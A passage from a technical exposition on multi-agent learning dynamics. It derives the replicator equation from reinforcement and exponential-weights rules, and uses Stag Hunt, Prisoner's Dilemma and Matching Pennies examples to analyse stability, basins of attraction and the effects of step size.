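The average change is $0.81 \times 0.010 - 0.10 \times 0.063 = 0.0018$. In general, if action $i$ has probability $x_i$ and average payoff $u_i$, its expected change is

$$\theta x_i(1-x_i)u_i - \theta x_i\sum_{j\ne i}x_j u_j = \theta\, x_i(u_i - \bar u),$$

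where $\bar u$ is the agent's average payoff over all its actions. This is the replicator equation multiplied by $\theta$.

The remaining steps remove the noise. Let each round last $\theta$ units of time, so that one unit contains $1/\theta$ rounds. The average change per unit of time is then $x_i(u_i - \bar u)$ for any $\theta$. Each round also adds a random error proportional to $\theta$. These errors are zero on average and partly cancel, so their total over one unit of time is proportional to $\sqrt\theta$. In the example, the error in a single round has a spread of about 0.022, twelve times the average change. If the policies stayed near 0.9 for one unit of time, the average change would add up to 0.18 and the noise to about 0.22. With $\theta = 0.0001$, the average change would still add up to 0.18, but the noise would fall to 0.022. As $\theta$ goes to zero, the noise vanishes and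 only the equation for the average change remains.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a theory of learning developed in the 1950s by the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller becomes the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit. Until then, the equation had mostly described biological populations.

The same method works for many other rules. *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* (Bournez and Cohen, 2018) covers any rule in which a randomly chosen agent changes its policy by $b$ times a random quantity that depends only on the agent's own action, cost and policy. If the expected value of that quantity approaches a continuous function of the joint policy as $b$ shrinks, the algorithm converges weakly to the corresponding differential equation, meaning that the probability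 distribution over whole paths concentrates around the equation's single path.

### Exponential weights

Exponential weights is a standard algorithm in online learning, also known as multiplicative weights. Each agent keeps a score for every action, adds $\delta u_i$ to it in each round, and picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The update is therefore

$$x_i(t+\delta) = \frac{x_i(t)\,e^{\delta u_i}}{\sum_j x_j(t)\,e^{\delta u_j}} .$$

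For small $\delta$ we can replace $e^{\delta u_i}$ by $1 + \delta u_i$, with an error of order $\delta^2$. The numerator becomes $x_i(1+\delta u_i)$ and the denominator $1 + \delta\bar u$, so

$$x_i(t+\delta) - x_i(t) = \delta\,x_i(u_i - \bar u) + O(\delta^2).$$

Dividing by $\delta$ and letting $\delta$ go to zero gives the replicator equation again. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) presents this derivation alongside those for two other rules with the same limit.

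The error is easy to see in the Stag Hunt with its original payoffs. If both agents hunt stag with probability 0.9, stag pays 4 on average and hare pays 2. With $\delta = 0.1$, one update gives

$$\frac{0.9\,e^{0.4}}{0.9\,e^{0.4} + 0.1\,e^{0.2}} \approx 0.917,$$

while the first-order prediction is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times (4 - 3.8) = 0.918$. Cutting the step to 0.01 makes the gap about a hundred times smaller.

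Part of this gap comes from predicting with a straight line, when the solution to the replicator equation curves slightly. Following the curve for 0.1 units of time gives 0.9173, against 0.9166 for the update. The rest arises because both agents are learning, but each responds for the whole step to the policy the other had at the start. If the partner's policy stayed fixed, exponential weights would solve the replicator equation exactly at any step size. This delay has almost no effect in the Stag Hunt, but it changes the outcome in other games.

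### Gradient ascent and the edge of the policy space

Under gradient ascent an agent can compute a step that would take a probability above 1 or below 0. Projected gradient ascent moves such a point back to the nearest valid policy:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta F(x_t)\big),$$

where $F$ collects each agent's payoff gradient, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection. The continuous-time counterpart is a projected dynamical system. In the version that Bichler and colleagues call locally projected, the joint policy follows $F$ except at the edge of the policy space, where the projection removes whatever part of $F$ points outwards.

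Joint stag lies on this edge, as does every other equilibrium in which the agents never randomise. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, the gradient of an agent's payoff with respect to its own stag probability is $10q - 7$. At joint stag this equals 3, so the agents are at rest only because their probabilities cannot go above 1. The right-hand side of the equation jumps there from 3 to 0. Because of this jump, the eigenvalue test, which needs a Jacobian, cannot be used, and the standard Lyapunov theorems, which assume that $f$ is continuous, do not apply. The edge can also create instability. Bichler and colleagues show an equilibrium that is globally asymptotically stable without constraints but not with them, because the motion along one edge leads away from it.

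Squared distance often still works as a Lyapunov function, because projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them farther apart. For the Stag Hunt, with stag probabilities $p$ and $q$, take $V = \tfrac12(1-p)^2 + \tfrac12(1-q)^2$. Then

$$\dot V = -(1-p)(10q-7) - (1-q)(10p-7),$$

which is negative whenever both probabilities are above 0.7 and at least one is below 1. The agents also arrive in finite time. If both start at 0.9, they reach joint stag after 0.04 units, whereas under the replicator equation they approach it for ever.

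Exponential weights and projection belong to one family, as Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) show in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*. In each case the agent adds up its payoffs and picks the policy with the highest total score minus a penalty. An entropy penalty gives the replicator equation, while a squared-distance penalty gives projection. With projection, the policy's path can have a kink when it reaches or leaves the edge of the set of possible policies.

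Mertikopoulos and Sandholm warn that one cannot always tell from the policy alone when it will leave the edge. Suppose two agents that choose policies by projecting their total scores have hunted stag together for 70 units of time, and stag now leads hare by about 210 in each agent's scores. If one agent switches to hare for good, stag's lead in the other agent's scores shrinks by 7 per unit of time, so that agent keeps hunting stag for about 30 units. An agent that had only just reached joint stag would stop hunting stag almost at once, although its policy was identical. The state of this system therefore has to include the scores.

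### What the equation guarantees about the algorithm

Stochastic approximation is the theory of algorithms of the form

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \gamma_n\big(F(x_n) + \xi_{n+1}\big),$$

where $\gamma_n$ is the step size in round $n$ and the noise $\xi_{n+1}$ is zero on average, given everything that happened before. Borkar (2008), in *Stochastic Approximation*, treats such an algorithm as a noisy discretisation of $\dot x = F(x)$. The strongest results need a reasonably smooth $F$, noise of limited size, a state that stays bounded (as probabilities do), and step sizes with

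$$\sum_n \gamma_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \gamma_n^2 < \infty .$$

The sum of the steps is the total time that passes in the equation, so it must be infinite or the agents may stop before reaching the rest point. The sum of the squared steps must be finite, to limit the total variance of the noise. Steps of $1/n$ satisfy both conditions. Constant steps violate the second, and steps of $1/n^2$ violate the first.

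Under these conditions the algorithm tracks the equation, in a sense that Benaïm (1999) develops in *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*. Suppose a solution of the equation starts from the algorithm's position at some moment, and the two are compared over the next $T$ units of time. For any fixed $T$, the largest distance between them goes to zero with probability one as the starting moment gets later. So if the algorithm keeps returning to some closed and bounded part of the basin of an asymptotically stable rest point, it converges to that point. When there are several such rest points, as in the Stag Hunt, chance in the early rounds can decide which one the agents reach.

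Shrinking steps slow an agent's recovery from a disturbance late in learning. With steps of $1/n$, only about $\ln(n/m)$ units of the equation's time pass between rounds $m$ and $n$. If the equation's deviations decay as $e^{-t}$, a deviation that arises in round $m$ shrinks to about $m/n$ of its original size by round $n$. Halving a deviation therefore takes about 1,000 rounds if it arises in round 1,000, and about a million if it arises in round 1,000,000.

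With a constant step, agents recover equally fast however long they have been learning, but the guarantee is weaker. Bauer and colleagues prove a typical guarantee of this kind for a modified form of Cross learning. For any fixed time $T$, the chance that the algorithm is more than $\varepsilon$ away from the equation's solution at time $T$ goes to zero as the step shrinks. Because we choose the step after $T$, the result does not cover a fixed step over unlimited time. If the equation has an asymptotically stable rest point and the agents start in its basin, a small enough step takes them close to it with a probability as near to one as we like. They may not stay there, because the noise never dies out.

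Some Lyapunov functions apply to the random algorithm directly. Bournez and Cohen study games with a Lyapunov function $V$ that is linear in each agent's policy when the other agents' policies are fixed. Only one agent updates at a time, so this linearity makes the expected value of $V$ after an update equal to $V$ at the expected new policy. $V$ therefore falls on average as the algorithm runs, and they use this to bound the expected time to reach an approximate equilibrium.

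The experiments by Bauer and colleagues suggest that a proven link to an equation is useful in practice. They compared their rule, which has such a link, with three more complicated ones in versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors with three, five and nine actions. All four approached the equilibrium with three actions, but only their rule did so reliably with nine. In a three-player version of Matching Pennies, all four failed. The equation predicted this for their own rule, since its Jacobian at the equilibrium has eigenvalues with positive real parts. They note that other settings might work for the other three rules, but without an equation it is hard to know which ones to try.

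### Why agents spiral outwards in Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, each of two agents shows heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both play heads with probability one half. The game has no cooperation to restore, but it is the clearest case in which an equilibrium's stability differs between a learning algorithm and the equation that models it.

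The natural candidate for a Lyapunov function is the KL divergence from equilibrium, summed over the agents:

$$D = \sum_{\text{agents}}\ \sum_i x_i^* \ln\frac{x_i^*}{x_i}.$$

Under the replicator equation, an agent's term in $D$ changes at the rate $-\sum_i x_i^*(u_i - \bar u)$, which is its current average payoff minus what the equilibrium policy would earn against the same opponent. In Matching Pennies, the equilibrium policy always earns 0 and the two agents' payoffs always cancel, so $\dot D = 0$. The joint policy moves around the equilibrium in a closed loop. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) has a version of this conservation law with a weight for each agent. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (2019) uses the law to show that no action's probability gets arbitrarily close to zero along such a path.

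Exponential weights with a fixed step breaks the law. Let $a$ and $b$ be the logarithms of the two agents' odds of playing heads. One update is

$$a \to a + 2\delta\tanh\tfrac b2, \qquad b \to b - 2\delta\tanh\tfrac a2,$$

and $D = \ln\cosh\tfrac a2 + \ln\cosh\tfrac b2$. The step is at right angles to the gradient of $D$, so it goes along the tangent to the loop. But the loop curves inwards, so the tangent leads outside it and $D$ rises at every step. Close to the equilibrium $D$ grows by a factor of about $1 + \delta^2$, exactly as the energy of the frictionless spring did. With $\delta = 0.1$ a small distance from equilibrium doubles about every 140 rounds. With $\delta = 0.01$ that takes about 14,000 rounds, so a smaller step slows the spiral without stopping it.

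Other algorithms show the same outward spiral. Bichler and colleagues find it for projected gradient ascent with a step of 0.05. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, cite a 2018 proof that a family of such algorithms moves away from mixed equilibria in zero-sum games. Bailey and colleagues then let the agents learn from the actions they actually drew. Even agents that start exactly at equilibrium leave it, and in the long run they spend almost all their time playing nearly pure strategies. Their average play over time still approaches equilibrium, so someone who looked only at averages would miss the instability.

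A small change to the rule can reverse the result. Optimistic multiplicative weights counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts the previous ones. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) proves that under this rule $D$ falls by an amount of order $\delta^3$ per round until the agents are close to a stationary point. The correction vanishes as the step shrinks, so both rules lead to the same replicator equation, and analysing that equation cannot show which rule converges.

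### Large steps and chaos

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show how far rules with the same limit can diverge. In their game an agent does best by choosing the less crowded of two options. It earns $\gamma_A$ for choosing A when the other picks B, $\gamma_B$ for choosing B when the other picks A, and nothing if they match. With $\gamma_A + \gamma_B = 1$ and a single population of agents who meet at random, the share choosing A follows

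$$\dot x = x(1-x)(\gamma_A - x).$$

Every start strictly between 0 and 1 converges to $\gamma_A$. They compared three discrete rules that lead to this equation:

- **Linear weights**, which multiplies each share by $1 + \delta u_i$ and rescales, converges at every step size.
- **Proportional imitation**, in which agents copy better-paid agents with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, converges at every step size for which the rule makes sense if $\gamma_A$ is below 1/3 or above 2/3. Closer to one half, large steps make the equilibrium unstable.
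- **Exponential weights** always loses convergence once $\delta$ exceeds $2/(\gamma_A\gamma_B)$. Unless the two gains are equal, still larger steps lead to chaos.

Chaos here has Li and Yorke's formal meaning, which requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and then move apart again, infinitely often. If the gains are equal, large steps instead lead almost every starting point to a two-step cycle in which too many agents choose A and then too many choose B.

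For $\gamma_A = 0.45$, exponential weights becomes unstable at a step of about 8. In the simulations, cycles of length three, a sign of chaos, appear at a step of about 55. These steps are very large. When everyone chooses A, an update with $\delta = 8$ multiplies the odds of choosing B by about 80, and one with $\delta = 55$ multiplies them by more than ten trillion. But only the product of step and payoff matters, so if the payoffs were a hundred times larger, instability would begin at a step of about 0.08.

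Chaos can also arise without large steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos cite Sato and colleagues, who found chaos in the replicator equation itself for two agents playing Rock-Paper-Scissors.

### Why strict equilibria survive finite steps

Each update of exponential weights multiplies a small deviation from the mixed equilibrium of the crowding game by $1 - \delta\gamma_A\gamma_B$. When $\delta$ is large, this factor falls below −1, and the agents overshoot the equilibrium and end up farther from it than they started. At joint stag the corresponding factor is $e^{-3\delta}$, where 3 is the payoff advantage of stag over hare. This factor lies between 0 and 1 for every positive $\delta$, so the agents never overshoot.

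The same holds for exponential weights at any strict equilibrium, provided the agents learn from average payoffs. Near the equilibrium, each agent's equilibrium action beats every alternative by at least some margin $m > 0$. Each update therefore multiplies the odds of an alternative against the equilibrium action by at most $e^{-\delta m}$, so a larger step only speeds up the return. For projected gradient ascent, Bichler and colleagues prove that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable if the step is small enough. Their bound is stricter than necessary in the Stag Hunt, where any step works if both agents start above 0.7, because each gradient is positive and the projection stops the agents at 1.

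Mixed equilibria are less robust to finite steps. Bauer and colleagues note that in games between separate agents, the replicator equation cannot make a fully mixed equilibrium asymptotically stable. At best the agents circle it, so $V$ does not fall steadily and cannot offset an error of order $\delta^2$. This limit does not apply to the crowding game, because all its agents belong to one population, and its mixed equilibrium does survive moderate steps. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) argues that even with a constant step, agents enter any small neighbourhood of an evolutionarily stable state and stay there. The mixed equilibrium of the crowding game is such a state, so the argument can hold only for steps that are small enough.

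### What deep networks add

When a neural network chooses the actions, training changes the policy indirectly, by changing the network's weights, of which there may be millions. The state of the system is then all the agents' weights, together with any running averages the training algorithm keeps. We can still average the updates and write down an equation, but proofs about it are scarce. Bauer and colleagues know of no rigorous convergence analysis of proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm, for several agents in non-cooperative games.

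Different weights can also give the same policy. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, and often a continuous family of weights gives the same policy. A cooperative equilibrium is then a set of weight settings instead of a single point. A Lyapunov function that measures distance from the cooperative policy is zero on the whole set, so it can prove at most that the agents return to the set. Bichler and colleagues describe proving convergence to sets of equilibria as an open research challenge for learning in games.

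Two agents with the same policy may also learn at very different speeds. In a toy network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and stag probability $1/(1+e^{-uv})$, the settings $u = v = 1$ and $u = 10$, $v = 0.1$ give the same policy. But under gradient ascent on the weights, $uv$ changes at a rate proportional to $u^2 + v^2$, so the network learns about fifty times as fast from the second setting.

The agents' relative learning speeds can decide whether they return to cooperation. Suppose a disturbance leaves one agent hunting stag with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.6. The first learns to hunt stag less often because its partner is below the 0.7 threshold, while the second learns to hunt stag more often because its partner is above it. If the second learns much faster, it passes 0.7 before the first drops below it, and both return to hunting stag. If the first learns much faster,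 both end up hunting hare. Because these speeds can depend on the agents' weights, the basin of attraction is a set of weights, and knowing the agents' policies after a disturbance may not be enough to tell whether they will return.

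## In a game without memory, does learning return to cooperation, and from how far?

In a game without memory, an agent's next action cannot depend on its partner's earlier actions. If each agent has two actions, its policy is a single probability, and the joint policy of two agents is a pair of probabilities. This is simple enough that we can work out exactly which disturbances the agents recover from.

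### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Full cooperation is a rest point of the replicator equation but not a stable one. To measure how the agents leave it, suppose both cooperate with probability $p$ and take $V = -\ln p$, which is zero at $p = 1$ and positive below it. Since $\dot p = -p(1-p)$,

$$\dot V = -\frac{\dot p}{p} = 1 - p,$$

so $V$ rises from every nearby start. A smaller push buys little time. The odds of cooperating, $p/(1-p)$, shrink as $e^{-t}$, so making the push ten times smaller delays the collapse by only 2.3 units of time.

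The benefit of cooperation, $b = 5$, does not appear in this calculation. An agent that cooperates with probability $p$ earns $5q - p$ when its partner cooperates with probability $q$, so its own policy affects only the second term. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) calls the first term non-strategic and notes that standard learning rules do not respond to such terms. Raising $b$ to 500 would make mutual defection far more wasteful without changing the agents' path.

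Other learning rules also fail to return to cooperation. Cooperation is a dominated action here because defection gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that dominated actions die out under every rule in a family where agents add up payoffs and subtract a penalty. This holds for each agent separately, so an agent learns to defect even if its partner always cooperates. Cooperation fades exponentially with an entropy penalty and disappears in finite time with a squared-distance penalty. For projected gradient ascent, Bichler and colleagues use squared distance as a Lyapunov function to show that mutual defection is globally asymptotically stable if the steps are small enough.

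### The Stag Hunt with one shared policy

Now let both agents hunt stag with the same probability $p$, as two copies of one agent would. The replicator equation then gives

$$\dot p = p(1-p)(10p-7), \qquad \dot V = -(1-p)(10p-7),$$

again with $V = -\ln p$. This time $V$ falls whenever $p$ lies between 0.7 and 1. Its sublevel sets are intervals that end at $p = 1$, so this function certifies joint stag's whole basin, every start above 0.7.

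Near $p = 1$ the factor $10p - 7$ is close to 3, so the deviation $1-p$ shrinks as $e^{-3t}$, a return rate of 3. Agents that start near the edge of the basin take longer, because they barely move at first. Reaching $p = 0.99$ takes 0.9 units of time from $p = 0.9$, 1.9 from 0.75 and 3.8 from 0.701.

The return rate is the advantage of stag over hare when the partner is reliable, $5 - 2 = 3$. The threshold, which sets the size of the basin, also depends on what an agent earns by hunting stag alone. If a lone stag hunter earned 0 instead of −5, the return rate would still be 3, but the threshold would drop from 0.7 to 0.4. Adding agents raises the threshold. If the hunt succeeds only when all ten agents take part, the advantage of stag is $10p^9 - 7$. The rate is still 3, but the agents return only from above 0.96. We can therefore infer little about how large a disturbance a group can survive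 from how quickly it recovers from tiny ones.

### Two separate agents

A disturbance often hits one agent harder than the other. If their stag probabilities are $p$ and $q$, the equations become

$$\dot p = p(1-p)(10q-7), \qquad \dot q = q(1-q)(10p-7).$$

Each agent's direction depends on its partner. With $V = -\ln p - \ln q$,

$$\dot V = -(1-p)(10q-7) - (1-q)(10p-7) = -\big[17(p+q) - 14 - 20pq\big].$$

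To turn this into a basin, let $m = \sqrt{pq}$. The sum $p+q$ is never less than $2m$, so

$$\dot V \le -\big[34m - 14 - 20m^2\big] = -2(1-m)(10m-7).$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever $m$ lies between 0.7 and 1. Since $V = -\ln(pq)$, its sublevel sets are the sets where $pq$ is at least some constant. The agents therefore return to joint stag from every start with

$$pq > 0.49 .$$

This $V$ cannot certify more, because the rest point at $p = q = 0.7$ lies exactly on the border.

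In this game we can also find the true boundary. Let $G(p) = 7\ln p + 3\ln(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.7$. Differentiating along a path gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}G(p) = \frac{d}{dt}G(q) = -(10p-7)(10q-7).$$

Suppose $p$ is above 0.7 and $q$ below it. Then $p$ falls and $q$ rises, while $G(p)$ and $G(q)$ climb towards the same peak at the same speed. Whichever is higher gets there first. If $q$ reaches 0.7 while $p$ is still above it, both agents go on to joint stag. If $p$ reaches 0.7 first, both go on to joint hare. The boundary is where they would arrive together:

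$$p^7(1-p)^3 = q^7(1-q)^3 .$$

The line $p = q$ also solves this equation, but the boundary is the other branch, which crosses that line at $(0.7, 0.7)$.

| One agent's stag probability | Partner must exceed, according to $V$ | Partner must actually exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

The start $(0.95, 0.4)$ returns to joint stag, but $V$ does not certify it because its product $pq$ is only 0.38. Any lower bound on $pq$ that admitted this start would also admit $(0.62, 0.62)$, which has a slightly higher product but leads to joint hare. The certified basin covers about 16% of the square of joint policies, and the true basin covers about 22%.

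The same argument shows how much relative learning speed matters after a disturbance to $(0.8, 0.6)$. At equal speeds the agents return to cooperation, although the product of their probabilities, 0.48, is just outside the range the certificate covers. At unequal speeds, each agent's $G$ rises in proportion to its speed. The first agent's $G$ has 0.28 to rise and the second's has 0.22, so they return unless the first agent learns more than about 1.3 times as fast as the second. If both agents' probabilities are above 0.7, they return at any relative speed, because both probabilities keep rising.

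The basin also changes with the learning rule. Under gradient ascent, $\dot p = 10q - 7$ and $\dot q = 10p - 7$, and the boundary is the straight line $p + q = 1.4$. The start $(0.95, 0.4)$ now lies below the boundary, so the agents end up hunting hare. Under the replicator equation, an agent at 0.95 changes its policy slowly because the factor $p(1-p)$ is small, which gives its partner time to recover, but gradient ascent has no such factor.

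### KL divergence and evolutionarily stable states

The function $-\ln p$ is the KL divergence of the current policy from always hunting stag. The general formula has one term for each action the equilibrium policy uses, and here it uses only one. We need a concept from evolutionary biology to see when this divergence falls in other games.

Consider a population whose members meet at random, and let $x$ list the shares of the actions and $f(x)$ their payoffs. A state $\hat x$ is evolutionarily stable if

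$$\hat x \cdot f(x) > x \cdot f(x)$$

for every other $x$ in some neighbourhood of $\hat x$. In words, if the population shifts slightly to $x$, the old mixture $\hat x$ would earn more than the population now earns on average. A small group of mutants therefore cannot spread.

Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, shows that a state in which every action has a positive share is evolutionarily stable exactly when the KL divergence $D$ from it is a local Lyapunov function of the replicator equation. Harper credits earlier versions to Ethan Akin and to Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund. The proof takes one line:

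$$\dot D = -\sum_i \hat x_i \frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} = -\big(\hat x \cdot f(x) - x\cdot f(x)\big).$$

The formula also works for pure states such as joint stag. The table shows the results for the two games above and for the crowding game, where an agent does best by choosing the less popular of two options. In each game, $p$ is the share of the first action.

| Game | State | Rate at which $D$ falls |
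|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | All cooperate | $-(1-p)$ |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | All defect | $p$ |
| Stag Hunt | All hunt stag | $(1-p)(10p-7)$ |
| Stag Hunt | 70% hunt stag | $-10(p-0.7)^2$ |
| Stag Hunt | All hunt hare | $p(7-10p)$ |
| Crowding game | Share $\gamma_A$ choose A | $(p-\gamma_A)^2$ |

A state is evolutionarily stable if the rate is positive at every nearby state. Mutual defection, joint stag, joint hare and the mixture in the crowding game all meet this condition.

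The crowding game shows why it matters whether the agents share a policy. Two separate agents can specialise, one always choosing A and the other always B, and neither then gains by switching. If their policies differ even slightly near the mixture, they move apart under the replicator equation, towards such a split. A proof that a population returns to a mixture therefore does not apply to two agents that learn separately.

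*Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to extend evolutionary stability to separate populations. One definition adds up the old policies' advantages over the new ones across both populations and requires the total to be positive. For two learning agents, this total equals the rate at which their summed KL divergence falls. Only pure states can meet the requirement, and every strict Nash equilibrium does. Other researchers proposed looser definitions to admit mixed states. Bichler and colleagues call the same inequality variational stability and cite a proof that, in games with finitely many actions, it is equivalent to the equilibrium being strict.

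Harper also states a discrete-time version of the result, for a rule that multiplies each action's share by its payoff and divides by the average payoff. The proof uses Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, and the result is false in general. For example, in Rock-Paper-Scissors with payoffs of 2.1 for a win, 1 for a tie and 0.1 for a loss, the equal mixture is evolutionarily stable, but under this rule a small deviation from it grows by about 11% per round. The steps are so large that they overshoot, as they do for exponential weights in Matching Pennies. With small enough steps, play returns to the mixture after a small deviation.

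*Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (Harper and Safyan, 2020) adds momentum, which carries a fraction $\beta$ of each update into the next. In the limit of small steps, the agents follow the same paths $1/(1-\beta)$ times as fast, so $\beta = 0.5$ would double the rate of return to joint stag from 3 to 6. Strong momentum can prevent convergence when steps are larger. In one simulation of a Rock-Paper-Scissors game, a population with $\beta = 0.9$ failed to converge at a step size of 0.01 but converged at 0.001.

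Agents also return to an evolutionarily stable state under many rules other than the replicator equation. *Gains in evolutionary dynamics* (Zusai, 2020) considers agents that occasionally reconsider their action, possibly with only some alternatives available, and switch if the gain exceeds a cost. The Lyapunov function is the average gain that agents can still expect from switching, after costs. The argument can fail for imitation, because agents may copy a common action even when its payoff is low. The replicator equation often describes imitation, so its stability needs a separate proof, which uses KL divergence.

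Zusai's function can certify a smaller basin than the true one. Suppose agents in the Stag Hunt switch to the better action without penalty. For $p$ above 0.7, their average gain from switching is $(1-p)(10p-7)$. This gain rises until $p$ reaches 0.85 and then falls, so the function certifies return only from starts above 0.85, although the agents return from every start above 0.7.

### Why strict equilibria attract

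Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove two general results for their family of learning rules, with any finite number of agents and actions:

- every Lyapunov stable joint policy is a Nash equilibrium;
- every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

For the first result, suppose a joint policy is not a Nash equilibrium. Then some agent gives positive probability to an action that earns less than another, by a margin that stays positive at nearby joint policies. As long as the agents stay nearby, the worse action's total score falls further and further behind, so its probability goes to zero. Its probability in the original joint policy is positive, so the agents cannot stay near that policy.

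The second proof tracks $z$, one agent's total score for hare minus its total score for stag. In the Stag Hunt, $\dot z = 7 - 10q$, where $q$ is the probability that the partner hunts stag, so $\dot z$ is close to −3 when the partner almost always hunts stag. As $z$ falls, the agent hunts stag more often, which keeps its partner's score difference falling too. Neither agent can leave the region where this happens, so both differences go to minus infinity and the probability of hunting hare goes to zero.

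Mertikopoulos and Sandholm make this precise for all their rules, including those whose state must include the scores, by replacing KL divergence with the Fenchel coupling, which compares a policy with a list of scores. With an entropy penalty and joint stag as the target, each agent's term is $\ln(1+e^z)$, which equals $-\ln p$, the function we started with.

The speed of return depends on the penalty as well as the payoff gap. With a gap of 3, deviations shrink roughly as $e^{-3t}$ under an entropy penalty, but only as $1/(3t)$ under a logarithmic penalty, a limiting case of the family. A moderate deviation therefore takes around 30 units of time to shrink to 1% under the logarithmic penalty, compared with one or two under the entropy penalty.

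These results assume continuous time and exact average payoffs. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, remove both assumptions. Their agents update in rounds and may see only the payoff of the action they took. For any probability below 1, agents that start close enough to a strict equilibrium still stay near it and converge to it with at least that probability. Convergence is not certain because a few misleading payoffs can drive the agents away permanently.

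Their proof bounds the Fenchel coupling in any round by its starting value, plus the accumulated random errors, minus the steady pull towards equilibrium. If the steps are small and shrink fast enough, the errors will probably never add up to enough to push play out of the neighbourhood. Agents that see only their own payoffs must also keep trying other actions, at a rate that fades to zero. Steps that shrink slightly faster than $n^{-2/3}$, with exploration that fades slightly faster than $n^{-1/3}$, meet the conditions. The theorem does not cover agents with constant steps, because their accumulated errors have no such limit.

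Strict equilibria are also robust to small changes in payoffs. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) describes them as the only Nash equilibria that stay where they are after any such change. Joint stag remains a strict equilibrium as long as a hare is worth less than 5. But it loses most of its basin as a hare's value rises from 2 to 4, with the threshold for a shared policy moving from 0.7 to 0.9, and the return rate drops from 3 to 1.

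### What happens at mixed equilibria

Separate agents that follow the replicator equation converge from all nearby starts only to strict equilibria. The reason they don't converge this way to mixed equilibria, as So and Ma explain, is that an agent's payoff is linear in its own policy, so changing that policy alone does not change the slope of its payoff. At an equilibrium where every action has positive probability, the diagonal blocks of the Jacobian are therefore zero, and the Jacobian's eigenvalues add up to zero. Either some eigenvalue has a positive real part, which makes the equilibrium unstable, or all the real parts are zero.

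At the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, the eigenvalues are 2.1 and −2.1, so agents that start nearby almost always leave. In Matching Pennies, the eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$. The agents move in closed loops around the equilibrium, so it is Lyapunov stable but not attracting.

Giannou and colleagues prove that mixed equilibria are not stable under noisy learning either. A random difference between two payoffs there immediately shifts the agent's probabilities, so the agents cannot stay arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. The proof uses a neighbourhood smaller than one update, so it does not establish how far the agents eventually drift.

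Some mixed equilibria can still be useful predictions. So and Ma study agents that move a fraction $\eta$ of the way, in each round, towards a smoothed best response, which maximises payoff minus $\beta$ times a penalty for predictable play. The penalty moves the rest point slightly away from the Nash equilibrium, but it can make the rest point asymptotically stable if $\eta$ is small enough. This works for every such penalty if the Jacobian's eigenvalues are purely imaginary throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium and remain so however each agent's updates are rescaled. Halving a small $\beta$ brings the rest point closer to the Nash equilibrium, but it also cuts the largest $\eta$ for which stability is guaranteed to about a quarter, so learning is slower.

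So and Ma also prove that, once we remove the non-strategic terms, no joint policy near such an equilibrium improves every agent's payoff. The mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt fails this test. Without those terms, each agent's payoff is $10(p-0.7)(q-0.7)$, so both gain if they move in the same direction, and the equilibrium is unstable.

The qualification about non-strategic terms matters because a stable mixed equilibrium can be much worse for everyone than an available alternative. Suppose we add 10 to each agent's payoff in Matching Pennies whenever its partner shows heads. Neither agent can affect its own bonus, so learning proceeds exactly as before and the mixed equilibrium is just as stable. But each agent earns an average of 5 there, while they would earn 11 and 9 if both always showed heads.

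### The worse equilibrium can be more stable

Strictness depends only on what an agent loses when it alone changes its policy, not on how well the agents do together. Joint hare is a strict equilibrium, as joint stag is, so it is also asymptotically stable, even though each agent receives 2 instead of 5.

In this Stag Hunt, joint hare is more robust than joint stag. An agent that hunts stag while its partner hunts hare gets −5 instead of 2, so the return rate to joint hare is 7, compared with 3 for joint stag. The basin of joint hare covers about 78% of the joint policies. The function $-\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)$ certifies convergence from most of this basin, covering every start at which the product of the two hare probabilities exceeds 0.09. If a disturbance carries the agents from joint stag into this region, learning leads them to joint hare, and they do not return to cooperation unless something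 else disturbs them.

Agents may also disagree about which equilibrium is better. In the Battle of the Sexes, two agents want to attend the same event, but one prefers opera and the other football. Going together to either event is a strict equilibrium, and Bichler and colleagues show that each equilibrium is locally stable under projected gradient ascent. Which event the agents settle on depends on their starting strategies.

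Changing the payoffs can change which equilibrium has the larger basin. In the Stag Hunt, joint stag would have the larger basin if a lone stag hunter lost less than 1 instead of 5, even if the reward for a successful hunt stayed the same. Lasting noise can also favour one equilibrium over the other, but after a one-off disturbance the outcome depends on which basin the agents land in.

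## Can remembering past play make cooperation stable?

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, agents learn to defect because nothing an agent does affects how its partner treats it. If they play many rounds and remember the earlier ones, each can make its cooperation depend on the other's, so a defection that raises an agent's payoff by 1 now may lower its later payoffs by more.

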